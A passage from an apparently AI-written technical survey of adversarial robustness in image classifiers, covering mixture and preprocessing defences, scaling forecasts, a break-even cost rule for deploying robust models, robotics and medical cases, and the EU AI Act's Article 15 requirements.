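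Now an attacker makes the accurate network certain that the picture is a dog. If the robust network still gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the mixture gives "cat" 48% and "dog" 46%, and is narrowly correct. If the robust network gives 70% and 20%, the mixture is wrong. In general, when the accurate network is certain of the wrong class, the mixture is correct only if the robust network's lead for the correct class exceeds (1 − α)/α, here 0.67. With α below one half, the required lead would be more than 1, which is impossible.

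Mixing the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one works only if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on an ordinary picture. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many robust networks, and MixedNUTS strengthens it. It rescales the robust network's scores, pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power, so that large gaps between the top two scores grow and small ones shrink. It also treats the accurate network's answer as completely certain, because an attack can make that network more confident in a wrong answer than it usually is in a right one. Neither network needs retraining. The method attacks a small set of images once, then tries 512 combinations of settings, which takes about ten seconds on a laptop.

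MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust component is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, and networks of that kind alone reach about 93.3% clean and 71% robust accuracy. Mixing therefore gains almost 2 points of clean accuracy and loses about 1 point of robust accuracy. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points to 83.08% and robust accuracy falls by 0.87 points to 41.80%. On ImageNet, the mixture reaches 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy.

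Every image passes through two networks, so the classifier runs more slowly. The robustness figures look reliable, since Bai and colleagues designed attacks specifically for the mixture, and on CIFAR-10 these gave a figure only 0.37 points lower than AutoAttack's. However, Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 beats the CIFAR-10 mixture on both accuracy and robustness with a single network. Mixing could still help if a transformer like that were paired with a more accurate network.

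### Adding noise and filtering the picture

In June 2026, *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, ETH Zürich) reported a preprocessor that seemed to add a lot of robustness for very little computation. The preprocessor adds random noise to each picture and then applies a bilateral filter many times, both during adversarial training and when the classifier is in use. The filter averages nearby pixels of similar colour, which removes noise but keeps edges sharp.

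Random noise makes the classifier hard to test because the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it. Expectation over transformation is a fairer attack that averages the gradient over many random draws. The table shows how much of the gain on CIFAR-10 remained under this attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy, without → with preprocessor | AutoAttack, without → with | With preprocessor, averaged attack |
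|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, 1 million synthetic images | 87.44% → 86.32% | 58.28% → 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 88.96% → 88.24% | 61.60% → 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 90.12% → 90.52% | 64.40% → 73.08% | 70.9% |

The small network's gain fell from 8.96 points to 4.08, so more than half of it came from the randomness misleading the attack. The larger networks kept more of their gains. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter also causes some gradient masking, but the preprocessor still helped against an attack they designed to bypass it.

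Their baselines are weaker than the published ones, for reasons they could not identify. *Better Diffusion Models* reports 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million images. Compared with those figures, the preprocessor gains about 3.6 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.9 points of clean accuracy.

The largest network tested with the preprocessor had a clean accuracy of 90.12%. Its accuracy was 74.32% under AutoAttack, 0.61 points above RobustBench's leader, but only 73.00% under the averaged attack. It is less accurate than the leader on clean images and, judged by the averaged attack, no more robust, though it needed only about a third of the training computation. Adaptive attacks frequently break defences that rely on randomness, as Huang and colleagues note, so even the accuracies measured under the averaged attack may be too high.

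### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues published the most detailed forecast of progress in 2024. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. To vary image quality, they used three diffusion-type generators and changed how many steps one of them took to make an image. They measured quality by FID, which is zero when the statistics of generated images match those of real ones and rises as they diverge. Their seven image collections had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

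They then fitted this formula to the results, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is a floor that remains however large both become, and only better images lower it. The loss itself combines errors on unaltered and attacked images, and a second fit converts it into robust accuracy:

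robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

This is accuracy under a forty-step attack, which is usually about one point above AutoAttack's figure. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these predictions:

| Network and training images | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 366 million weights, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.70 | 73.6% |
| The same, with FID 0 | 0.64 | 78.0% |
| Unlimited weights and images, FID 1.65 | 0.56 | 83.7% |
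| Unlimited weights and images, FID 0 | 0.48 | 89.8% |

The first row describes the model that now leads RobustBench. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it after fitting the formula, and it reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a percentage point higher than the formula predicted. One reason may be that they mixed one real photograph with every seven synthetic images.

The formula also implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training set. With the same training computation, a WideResNet with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier model, which had 267 million weights. Their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.11% and 93.25% respectively.

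Returns diminish quickly because the exponents are small. Halving the first two terms for the leading model would take about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images, or some 370 times the computation, and would add only 5 points of robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images. The leading model took a little over 10²¹. They equate 10³⁰ operations to running 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024 for 3,000 years.

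The accuracy ceiling is much less certain than the short-term predictions. The formula assumes a floor on the loss, and the data come from networks whose losses are far above it. A second formula, which fits the low-quality images better, has a floor of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at 86.8%. A third method has no floor. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the three methods predict losses of 0.61, 0.63 and 0.50, or accuracies of about 80%, 79% and 88%.

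The forecast also assumes that developers keep using WideResNets, and the 2025 transformer partly tests that assumption. For a WideResNet with as many weights as ViT-L/2, the formula predicts about 73% accuracy on the forty-step attack, or 72% under AutoAttack, even if we count all 500 million training examples as different images. The transformer reached 74.97%. A better design can therefore beat the predicted curve by a few points, but 74.97% is too far below 90% to test the ceiling.

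Past progress was also faster than the formula predicts from scale alone. Stalder and colleagues fitted a straight line to earlier models and found that robust accuracy rose about 4.2 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, whereas the formula gives about 2 points for the leading model. Earlier developers also improved their images and methods as they scaled up, and the 10³⁰ estimate leaves out future improvements in design and training methods.

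### Pictures that change class within the budget

Bartoldson and colleagues compared the predicted ceiling with human performance, using the test in which three people and GPT-4 reclassified the leading model's 2,629 failures. Of those images, 727 no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had made the picture look like another class rather than just blurring it.

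The three people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 pictures. To estimate accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed people would correctly classify all the other 7,371 attacked pictures. This gives 90.46%, close to the 89.8% from the formula. The same assumption gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

The close match between 90.46% and 89.8% is only weak evidence that both are right. The raters were three colleagues who knew what the study was about, and a different panel could easily have produced an estimate a few points higher or lower. People would also make some mistakes on the 7,371 pictures that the raters did not classify. The attack targeted the network, and one aimed at human vision might fool people more often. For these last two reasons, 90.46% is probably too high an estimate of human accuracy under attack.

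The comparison with unaltered pictures is also flawed, because each person classified the attacked pictures first and the originals afterwards. Some of the improvement on the originals could therefore come from practice or from recognising a picture. These effects probably can't explain most of the difference, because average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures, and each person's was at least 21% lower.

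Even so, the study is good evidence that 8/255 is too large a budget for some CIFAR-10 pictures. If the count of 727 is right, a classifier that answers as people do could score at most 92.7% on this test. The true limit may be lower, because the attack stops at any change that fools the network and does not look for changes that would fool people.

This also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that image classes are well separated. They compared only existing photographs, and an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 can turn a photograph of a horse into an image people call a dog.

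Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 pictures from the test, which raises the leading model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This correction can only raise the model's score, because they looked for invalid pictures only among its failures.

### Networks that ignore real changes

Some of the leading model's successes may be invalid as well. If an allowed change turns a horse into a dog and the network still labels the image "horse", the benchmark counts the label as correct, although it is now wrong. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and others argued that training a network to ignore every small change can make it ignore changes to the true class.

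Adversarial training can teach this mistake directly. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that could pass for either a dog or a horse after the ten-step attack used in training. The network is still trained to label it "horse". They do not measure how often this happens. A simple test would be to show people attacked pictures on which the network kept its original answer and count how often people disagree with the network. Preferably, the pictures would be altered specifically to change what people see.

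*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) compared four robust ImageNet networks with people on pictures well outside the budget. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

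On pictures designed so that its prediction differed from another network's, each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches any choice a person makes, so the finding is that none of the four did noticeably better than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network matched them more than 85% of the time.

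This problem does not affect the results from 17 other robust networks, which Reznik and colleagues did not use to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

The pictures lie outside the 4/255 budget around any real photograph, so these disagreements do not contradict the networks' robustness scores. The study doesn't show that adversarial training makes networks less like people, because it includes no undefended networks. Earlier work on smaller images found that when a robust and an undefended network gave different labels, people tended to agree with the robust one.

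## When is robustness worth its cost in a high-risk system?

A robust classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than an undefended one, and it prevents mistakes only when somebody attacks it. If all mistakes do equal harm, the leading CIFAR-10 model is worth using when attackers alter more than 1.5% to 7.3% of its pictures, depending on which undefended model it replaces. The threshold is much lower if mistakes under attack do more harm than others, and much higher if attackers use methods that the classifier was not trained to resist.

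### A break-even rule

Suppose that attackers alter a share q of the pictures a classifier receives. An ordinary mistake costs 1 and a mistake under attack costs k. The undefended model has a clean error of e and gets every attacked picture wrong. The robust model has a clean error of e + Δ and a robust accuracy of R. The average cost per picture is then

undefended model: (1 − q)e + qk

robust model: (1 − q)(e + Δ) + qk(1 − R)

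The robust model is cheaper when the damage it prevents, qkR, exceeds the damage from its extra ordinary mistakes, (1 − q)Δ. Solving for q gives

q > Δ / (Δ + kR)

The leading CIFAR-10 model has 1.10 points more clean error than the leaderboard's undefended model, and its robust accuracy is 73.71%. With k = 1, the robust model is the better choice when q is above 1.10 / (1.10 + 73.71), or about 1.5%. Against the best undefended model, Δ is 5.82 points and the threshold is about 7.3%. The higher threshold applies to anyone who could run that better undefended model.

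The table gives the threshold for several robust models. Except in the first row, each is compared with the best undefended model on the same dataset, which is assumed to have no robustness.

| Robust model | Δ (points) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader, against the leaderboard's undefended model | 1.10 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| CIFAR-10 leader | 5.82 | 7.3% | 0.78% | 0.079% |
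| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/2 of 2025 | 3.74 | 4.8% | 0.50% | 0.050% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 20.86 | 32.8% | 4.7% | 0.49% |
| ImageNet, MIMIR Swin-L | 12.38 | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| ImageNet, AdvXL | 7.1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

When attacks are very harmful, the threshold is almost inversely proportional to k. But k can also be less than 1, as in a spam filter, where blocking an important email usually does more harm than letting an advertisement through. With k = 0.1, the CIFAR-10 leader would be worth using only if attackers altered more than 44% of the pictures.

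Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues published the same rule for k = 1 in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021). They put the threshold at about 17% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The threshold calculated from that network's accuracies is 15% if the undefended model has no robustness, and higher if it has any.

Samsinger and colleagues also used the rule to compare training settings for *Adversarial Training for Free!*, which reuses each batch of images several times. Below an attack share of about 10%, the undefended model was best. Two repeats were best between 10% and 30%, and eight were best above that. Four or ten repeats were never best.

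The same calculation suggests that a heavy weight on robustness is not worthwhile in most systems. In the 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when errors on altered and unaltered pictures are equally harmful, raising the TRADES weight from 2 to 5 is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than 59% of the pictures, while the threshold for raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 is 14%.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) assume, more generously, that attacks never reduce a robust model's accuracy. In their example, an undefended model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model is worthwhile if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of up to 0.95 points. With the CIFAR-10 leader's actual robust accuracy, the allowable loss falls to 0.74 points.

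If robust training adds D to the cost of each prediction, it is worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than D / (Aq − Δ), where A is the undefended model's accuracy. For example, with A = 95%, q = 2% and Δ = 1 point, a mistake must cost more than about 111 times D. Raff and colleagues say robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That seems too high to come from the attacks alone, since Bartoldson and colleagues' count gives a factor of nine for a ten-step attack.

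### Attackers who adapt and mistakes that repeat

The rule treats q as fixed, but attackers can respond to a defence. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, attacking is profitable when its chance of success exceeds

(cost of an attack + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure)

If an attack costs 1, success earns 100 and failure carries no penalty, attacking is profitable whenever more than 1% of attempts succeed. The leading CIFAR-10 model has a robust error of 26.29%, so it would not deter attackers. But if each failure cost the attacker 400, for instance through a banned account, attacks would be profitable only above a success rate of about 80%. The robust model would then deter attackers whom the undefended one would not, a benefit that the break-even rule leaves out.

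Samsinger and colleagues expect penalties to be negligible in practice, so attackers will alter every input they can reach. The important quantity is then the share of inputs that attackers can reach, which the researchers think could be as low as 1%.

The case for robustness is weaker when an attacker can try several pictures and needs only one success, as with a locked door. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of fooling the leading CIFAR-10 model at least once is 78% with five pictures and 95% with ten. Robust accuracy on single pictures therefore overstates the protection in such a system.

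A successful attack can also be harder for the rest of the system to correct than an ordinary mistake, which raises k. A car's camera photographs a road sign many times, so if the classifier misreads one picture by chance, the system can use later pictures to correct the mistake. A sticker on the sign appears in every picture and can cause the same error each time.

The threshold is also only as reliable as the robust accuracy, R, used to calculate it. When the k-winners-take-all defence is compared with the leaderboard's undefended model, the robust accuracy in the original paper gives a threshold of 23%, while the best known estimate gives 68%.

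### Robots and simulated driving

In the most detailed test in a high-risk application, robust training made robots perform worse. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 models for three tasks to check whether newer training methods had made the loss of accuracy acceptable.

For the driving task, networks learned from a human driver to predict the curvature of the road from a camera image. Lechner and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with four variants: a larger version, a smoother activation function with stronger regularisation, a different form of adversarial training, and a vision transformer. They trained each with budgets from 0 to 8/255, then ran 400 simulated drives for every combination, counting a crash whenever the car left the road. The training data came from summer and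 winter, but half the test drives were in autumn or at night.

Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter drives without crashing. No network adversarially trained with the larger perturbation budgets drove safely. The larger network and the transformer tolerated adversarial training better than the original network, but no adversarially trained network could handle the autumn and night drives. Ordinary training produced the best driving performance across the four conditions.

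Nobody attacked the simulated cars, so these drives measure only how much a defense worsens driving when there is no attack. An undefended network might do much worse under attack. But the results show how a loss of accuracy can grow once a network controls a vehicle, because each steering error changes the next image the network receives.

The second task was recognising three hand gestures that switch a mobile robot between modes. The dataset had only 2,029 images, so Lechner and colleagues started from networks pretrained on other images and collected 459 new images for testing. Ordinary training gave the highest test accuracy and no robustness. Some networks trained at 1/255 or 2/255 reached at least 80% test accuracy and had some robustness at 8/255. The best of these were less accurate than the best undefended networks, by more than one standard deviation for convolutional networks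 and more than two for transformers. With five training runs per setting, the smaller difference is weak evidence of a loss in accuracy.

For the third task, a network steered a robot using 541 laser distance readings. Its training was meant to guarantee that the robot would never drive forward into an obstacle, which is a different property from resisting small changes to the input. The guarantee reduced accuracy by around 10%. Earlier experiments with a physical robot suggested that 80% accuracy was necessary, and no network with the guarantee reached that level.

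Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". Elsewhere they compare the accuracy loss only with the improvements from newer training methods, and their experiments support this narrower claim better. The results may also be out of date, because the driving networks had at most 7.7 million weights and none of the training sets included the synthetic images that have since reduced the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. However, small datasets are common in robotics, and limited data is one of the most likely causes of the accuracy loss.

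### Medical images

Robustness research has paid less attention to medical images than to the standard datasets. *SORA*, which compares fast adversarial training methods, includes medical images because they are important but "less frequently tested".

Whether such training is worthwhile depends on who could alter a scan. Raff and colleagues argue that changing a medical image undetected is considerably harder than changing the patient's record, which would have the same effect. If they are right, q is very small for a hospital's own scans. It could be larger where the person submitting the image gains from a particular diagnosis, as in an insurance claim.

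Suppose a hospital classifies 100,000 scans and attackers alter ten of them, so that q is small. If a medical classifier had the same Δ and R as the CIFAR-10 leader has compared with the best undefended model, robust training would prevent about seven mistakes under attack and cause about 5,800 on unaltered scans. Robust training would be worthwhile only if a mistake under attack did at least 790 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Real medical classifiers will have different accuracies, but the imbalance would remain large unless Δ were close to zero.

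### Which classes lose the most accuracy?

Some classes can lose much more accuracy than the average Δ. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks at 8/255. The table shows the two classes with the highest clean error and the two with the lowest after ordinary training. The last column gives the result of the break-even rule for each class, with k = 1.

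| Class | Clean error, ordinary → robust training | Robust accuracy after robust training | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 17.3% | 58% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 33.6% | 33% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 65.7% | 6% |
| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 59.2% | 5% |

With robust training, the cat class loses the most clean accuracy and gains the least robustness. If "cat" were the class that mattered most for safety, robust training would be hard to justify even under frequent attack. The pattern is less clear in relative terms, because clean error grew by a factor of 3.4 for cars and 3.1 for cats.

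*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that normally trained networks have differences between classes and that adversarial training tends to widen them. Xu and colleagues describe these differences as negligible after ordinary training, but their own figures for cats and cars suggest otherwise. Benz and colleagues add that an attacker can target the weakest class, which would be especially dangerous if that class were "human" in a self-driving car.

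A simple model by Xu and colleagues explains why robust training can favour easy classes. Each picture has a single feature, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the easy class, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the hard class. The threshold with the lowest average clean error is −0.34. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves each class 0.5 towards the other, and the threshold with the lowest average error under attack is −0.08. Moving to this threshold raises clean error in the hard class from 12.1% to 14.9% and lowers it in the easy class from 4.9% to 2.8%, so the average hardly changes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also fell in the easy classes, so the model explains only part of the result.

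Training can reduce these differences. Xu and colleagues proposed giving more weight to the worst-performing classes, but *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that this harms the better ones. Its method instead adjusts the strength of the attack for each class, with a reported gain of 5 to 10% in worst-class accuracy over other methods. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many later attempts and proposes a way to measure the differences in an existing model without attacking or retraining it. For a high-risk system, developers should calculate the break-even share separately for each important class, using the cost of mistakes in that class.

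### Do attackers keep to a per-pixel budget?

The rule counts only attacks that the robust model was trained to resist, and real attackers may have no reason to limit themselves to these. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018) looked for a real product or service that an attacker could defeat only with changes too small to see, but found no compelling example.

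In the cases they did find, the attacker has more freedom:

- Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a filter that recognises the broadcast. The viewers don't mind obvious cropping or a border, as long as they can follow the match.
- A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original picture to stay close to.
- A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that looks natural to the guards.
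- Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

Stickers and printed patches also fall outside the budget, since they change a small area by a large amount. They have practical limits too. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed sticker, worn on a hat, that hides the wearer from face recognition. It worked much less well on systems other than the one it was designed for, and a strange sticker may draw the attention the wearer wants to avoid.

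A network that resists attacks within a small budget can still fail when the changes exceed it. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its budget. When they changed only the background and left each digit intact, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a single line across the picture at a random angle, and needed a median of six tries to find a mistake.

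The simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe is to submit unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This takes 16 attempts on average against the leading defended model on CIFAR-10, compared with 200 against the best undefended model. They therefore argue that a defence should be assumed to make a system less secure if it raises the error rate on unmodified pictures.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument. He points out that mistakes differ in how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that one attack may work on many models. The fast gradient sign method finds a mistake on most pictures for an undefended network without searching. He thinks developers should choose a model for a realistic mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs. In one such comparison in the paper, a defence beats an undefended model if attackers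 are present at least 7.1% of the time. That comparison used a ten-step attack, so a stronger attack would probably raise the threshold.

High-risk systems also have to cope with changes that nobody intends. Wind can knock over a stop sign, and a pedestrian can wear a shirt with a road sign on it. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel usually exceeds any small per-pixel budget, though people barely notice it. In the driving simulations, robust training made the networks worse at handling two such changes, autumn and night.

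### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

Robustness to one kind of attack often gives little protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design against different attacks. One attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. Another could make changes totalling up to 2000/255 across the whole image (an ℓ1 bound). A third rotated the image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images.

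| Trained against | No attack | Per-pixel attack | ℓ1 attack | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Per-pixel | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | 82.5% |
| Per-pixel and ℓ1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – |
| Per-pixel and rotation | 93.1% | 69.6% | – | 75.2% |

Training against per-pixel changes raised accuracy against rotation and shift by only 3.0 points. When the undefended model already has some robustness, R in the break-even rule becomes the gain in robust accuracy. With k = 1, the per-pixel network is therefore worth using above an attack share of 5% if attackers use per-pixel changes, but only above 55% if they rotate the images. Against attackers who rotate images, a network trained against rotation is worth using above an attack share of 1%.

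Robustness to one type of attack can carry over to another better than the reverse. The network trained against the ℓ1 attack kept 53.4% accuracy under the per-pixel attack, while the network trained against the per-pixel attack kept only 16.4% under the ℓ1 attack.

Tramèr and Boneh explain the conflict with the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a per-pixel attacker can reverse the many weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature but not the weak ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, reversing the strong feature takes a total change of just over 1, while cancelling the weak ones takes 300. A classifier therefore fails against the ℓ1 attacker if it relies on the strong feature, and against the per-pixel attacker if it relies on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average better than 50%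 accuracy across the two attacks, which is what guessing would achieve.

On real images the conflict is milder. Training against two attacks at once protected networks from both, though with lower robust accuracy than training against each attack alone. Attackers could still do better by mixing the two attacks in the same picture than by choosing one for each picture. Mixing lowered the accuracy of the network trained against per-pixel changes and rotation from 65.7% to 56.0%.

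### Is a per-pixel test still a useful minimum?

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) accept that real attackers have other options, but defend robustness within the per-pixel budget as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

A classifier cannot be more robust to an attacker who can exceed the per-pixel budget than to one who must stay within it. An undefended model that scores close to 0% on the per-pixel test therefore offers no assurance against an attacker with full control of the image. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can define precisely which images mean the same thing to a person, so no better formal test is available.

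The logic doesn't cover an attacker who works through a camera. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign can change part of the scene a lot, but cannot set every pixel in the car's image to an exact value. Mangal and colleagues recognise that the per-pixel test is both too strict and too lenient for this attacker. A model could fail the test and still resist stickers, or pass it and still be fooled by them.

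According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his colleagues originally studied small changes as a toy problem and hoped that solving it would help with other problems. *Position* (2025), which criticises research on attacks against language models, finds that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved. That is a good reason to keep using the test to measure progress, but a weaker reason to install a robust model in a particular system, because requiring robustness to small changes, even as a minimum, can do more harm than good if attackers have easier methods.

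### Other protections

Restricting access can reduce the number of attacks and their chance of success. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a security key before anyone can submit inputs. They also recommend retraining the model regularly, since an attack prepared on an old version may not work on a new one. They cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

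Keeping a model secret can therefore make robust training harder to justify. Suppose attacks on the best undefended CIFAR-10 model succeed 33% of the time, leaving it with 67% accuracy on attacked pictures. Even if the robust leader lost no accuracy under these weaker attacks, it would beat the undefended model by only 27 points, and the break-even share at k = 1 would rise from 7.3% to 18%. The 33% figure comes from other experiments, and success rates depend on the models and the budget, so this is only an illustration.

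Checking a random sample of predictions helps estimate q. If careful relabelling finds no mistakes in 300 predictions, then with 95% confidence successful attacks affect fewer than 1% of inputs. This is enough to rule out robust training at the 7.3% threshold. When k is 100 and the threshold is 0.079%, an audit would need about 3,800 predictions without a mistake, but even the best undefended model would make about 19 ordinary mistakes in a sample that size. Auditors would have to tell these apart from attacks, which is difficult when the changes are invisible. A past audit is also little help in predicting future attacks by someone who has not started yet.

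Detectors try to recognise attacked pictures and reject them. Gilmer and colleagues note that this can work when the attacker's method is fixed, because the defender can learn what the attacked pictures have in common. Carlini and Wagner defeated many detectors by designing attacks to evade them. Tramèr and Boneh describe a case where detection is easy, because rotation leaves black pixels at the edges of the picture. A system could send pictures with black edges to a network trained on rotations and all others to a network trained on per-pixel attacks. It would average 76.8% accuracy across the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for the best single network trained on both. An attacker could defeat this detector by filling in the edges.

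A classifier can also decline to answer. Mangal and colleagues discuss systems that try to prove, for each picture they receive, that no change within the budget would alter the answer, and refuse the picture if the proof fails. If the proof succeeds, the original picture would have received the same answer. An attacker within the budget therefore can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, but can still force the system to refuse pictures by pushing them towards the decision boundary.

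With current certified networks, refusals would be common even without an attack. AD-CERT, one of the best on CIFAR-10, could give an answer that was both correct and proven robust on 65.08% of unaltered test pictures at 2/255, and on 35.84% at 8/255. The system would need another way to decide on nearly all the rest, except those where the network's answer was proven robust but wrong. This may be acceptable in a system with few inputs and time for review, but not in a moving car, where decisions can't wait for review.

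Human review reduces the damage from both kinds of mistake. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, a camera misreads a number plate, but a person can check the photograph before anyone has to pay a fine. Attacks can also fool reviewers. In the test by Bartoldson and colleagues, three people correctly classified only about 64% of the attacked pictures that the leading CIFAR-10 model had misclassified. These pictures were tiny, and people would probably do better on sharper ones.

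Extra sensors can help if an attacker has to fool them all at once. Some phones recognise their owner's face from both a depth image and an ordinary one, but Gilmer and colleagues note that such a system has already been beaten. They recommend designing cars to stay safe when the sign detector fails, because cars must handle missing signs anyway.

Raff and colleagues think these measures are enough for most companies, except those whose model or data has already been stolen and those whose product customers can take apart. Taking a product apart gives attackers full knowledge of the model, which makes their attacks most effective. They cite an antivirus program whose users could extract its list of trusted files and copy pieces of it into malicious files. Many high-risk image classifiers fall under the second exception, because they run inside cars, cameras and medical devices that anyone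 can buy.

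## What do laws and standards require when accuracy and robustness conflict?

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, but it sets no minimum for either. The provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. These requirements will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most of the technical standards that should explain how to meet them are unfinished.

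### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page has five paragraphs:

1. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
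3. Providers must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans can help. Systems that keep learning after sale must limit the risk that biased outputs become new inputs.
5. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The protections must suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples.

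The Act uses "robustness" differently from most machine learning papers. In paragraph 4, robustness concerns errors and faults, while paragraph 5 covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) instead uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert it. Paragraph 2 mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, so benchmarks could arguably satisfy it without testing any attack.

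None of the five paragraphs specifies a perturbation budget, an attack or a minimum score. Under paragraph 3 alone, a provider could declare 99% clean accuracy and leave out robust accuracy. Article 13 partly closes this gap because, according to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), the instructions must also include information about robustness and cybersecurity, such as metrics, and their limitations. But the provider still chooses the metric and could measure robustness against a weak attack.

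### When the rules apply

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, which include some in education, employment and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026.
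- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2027.

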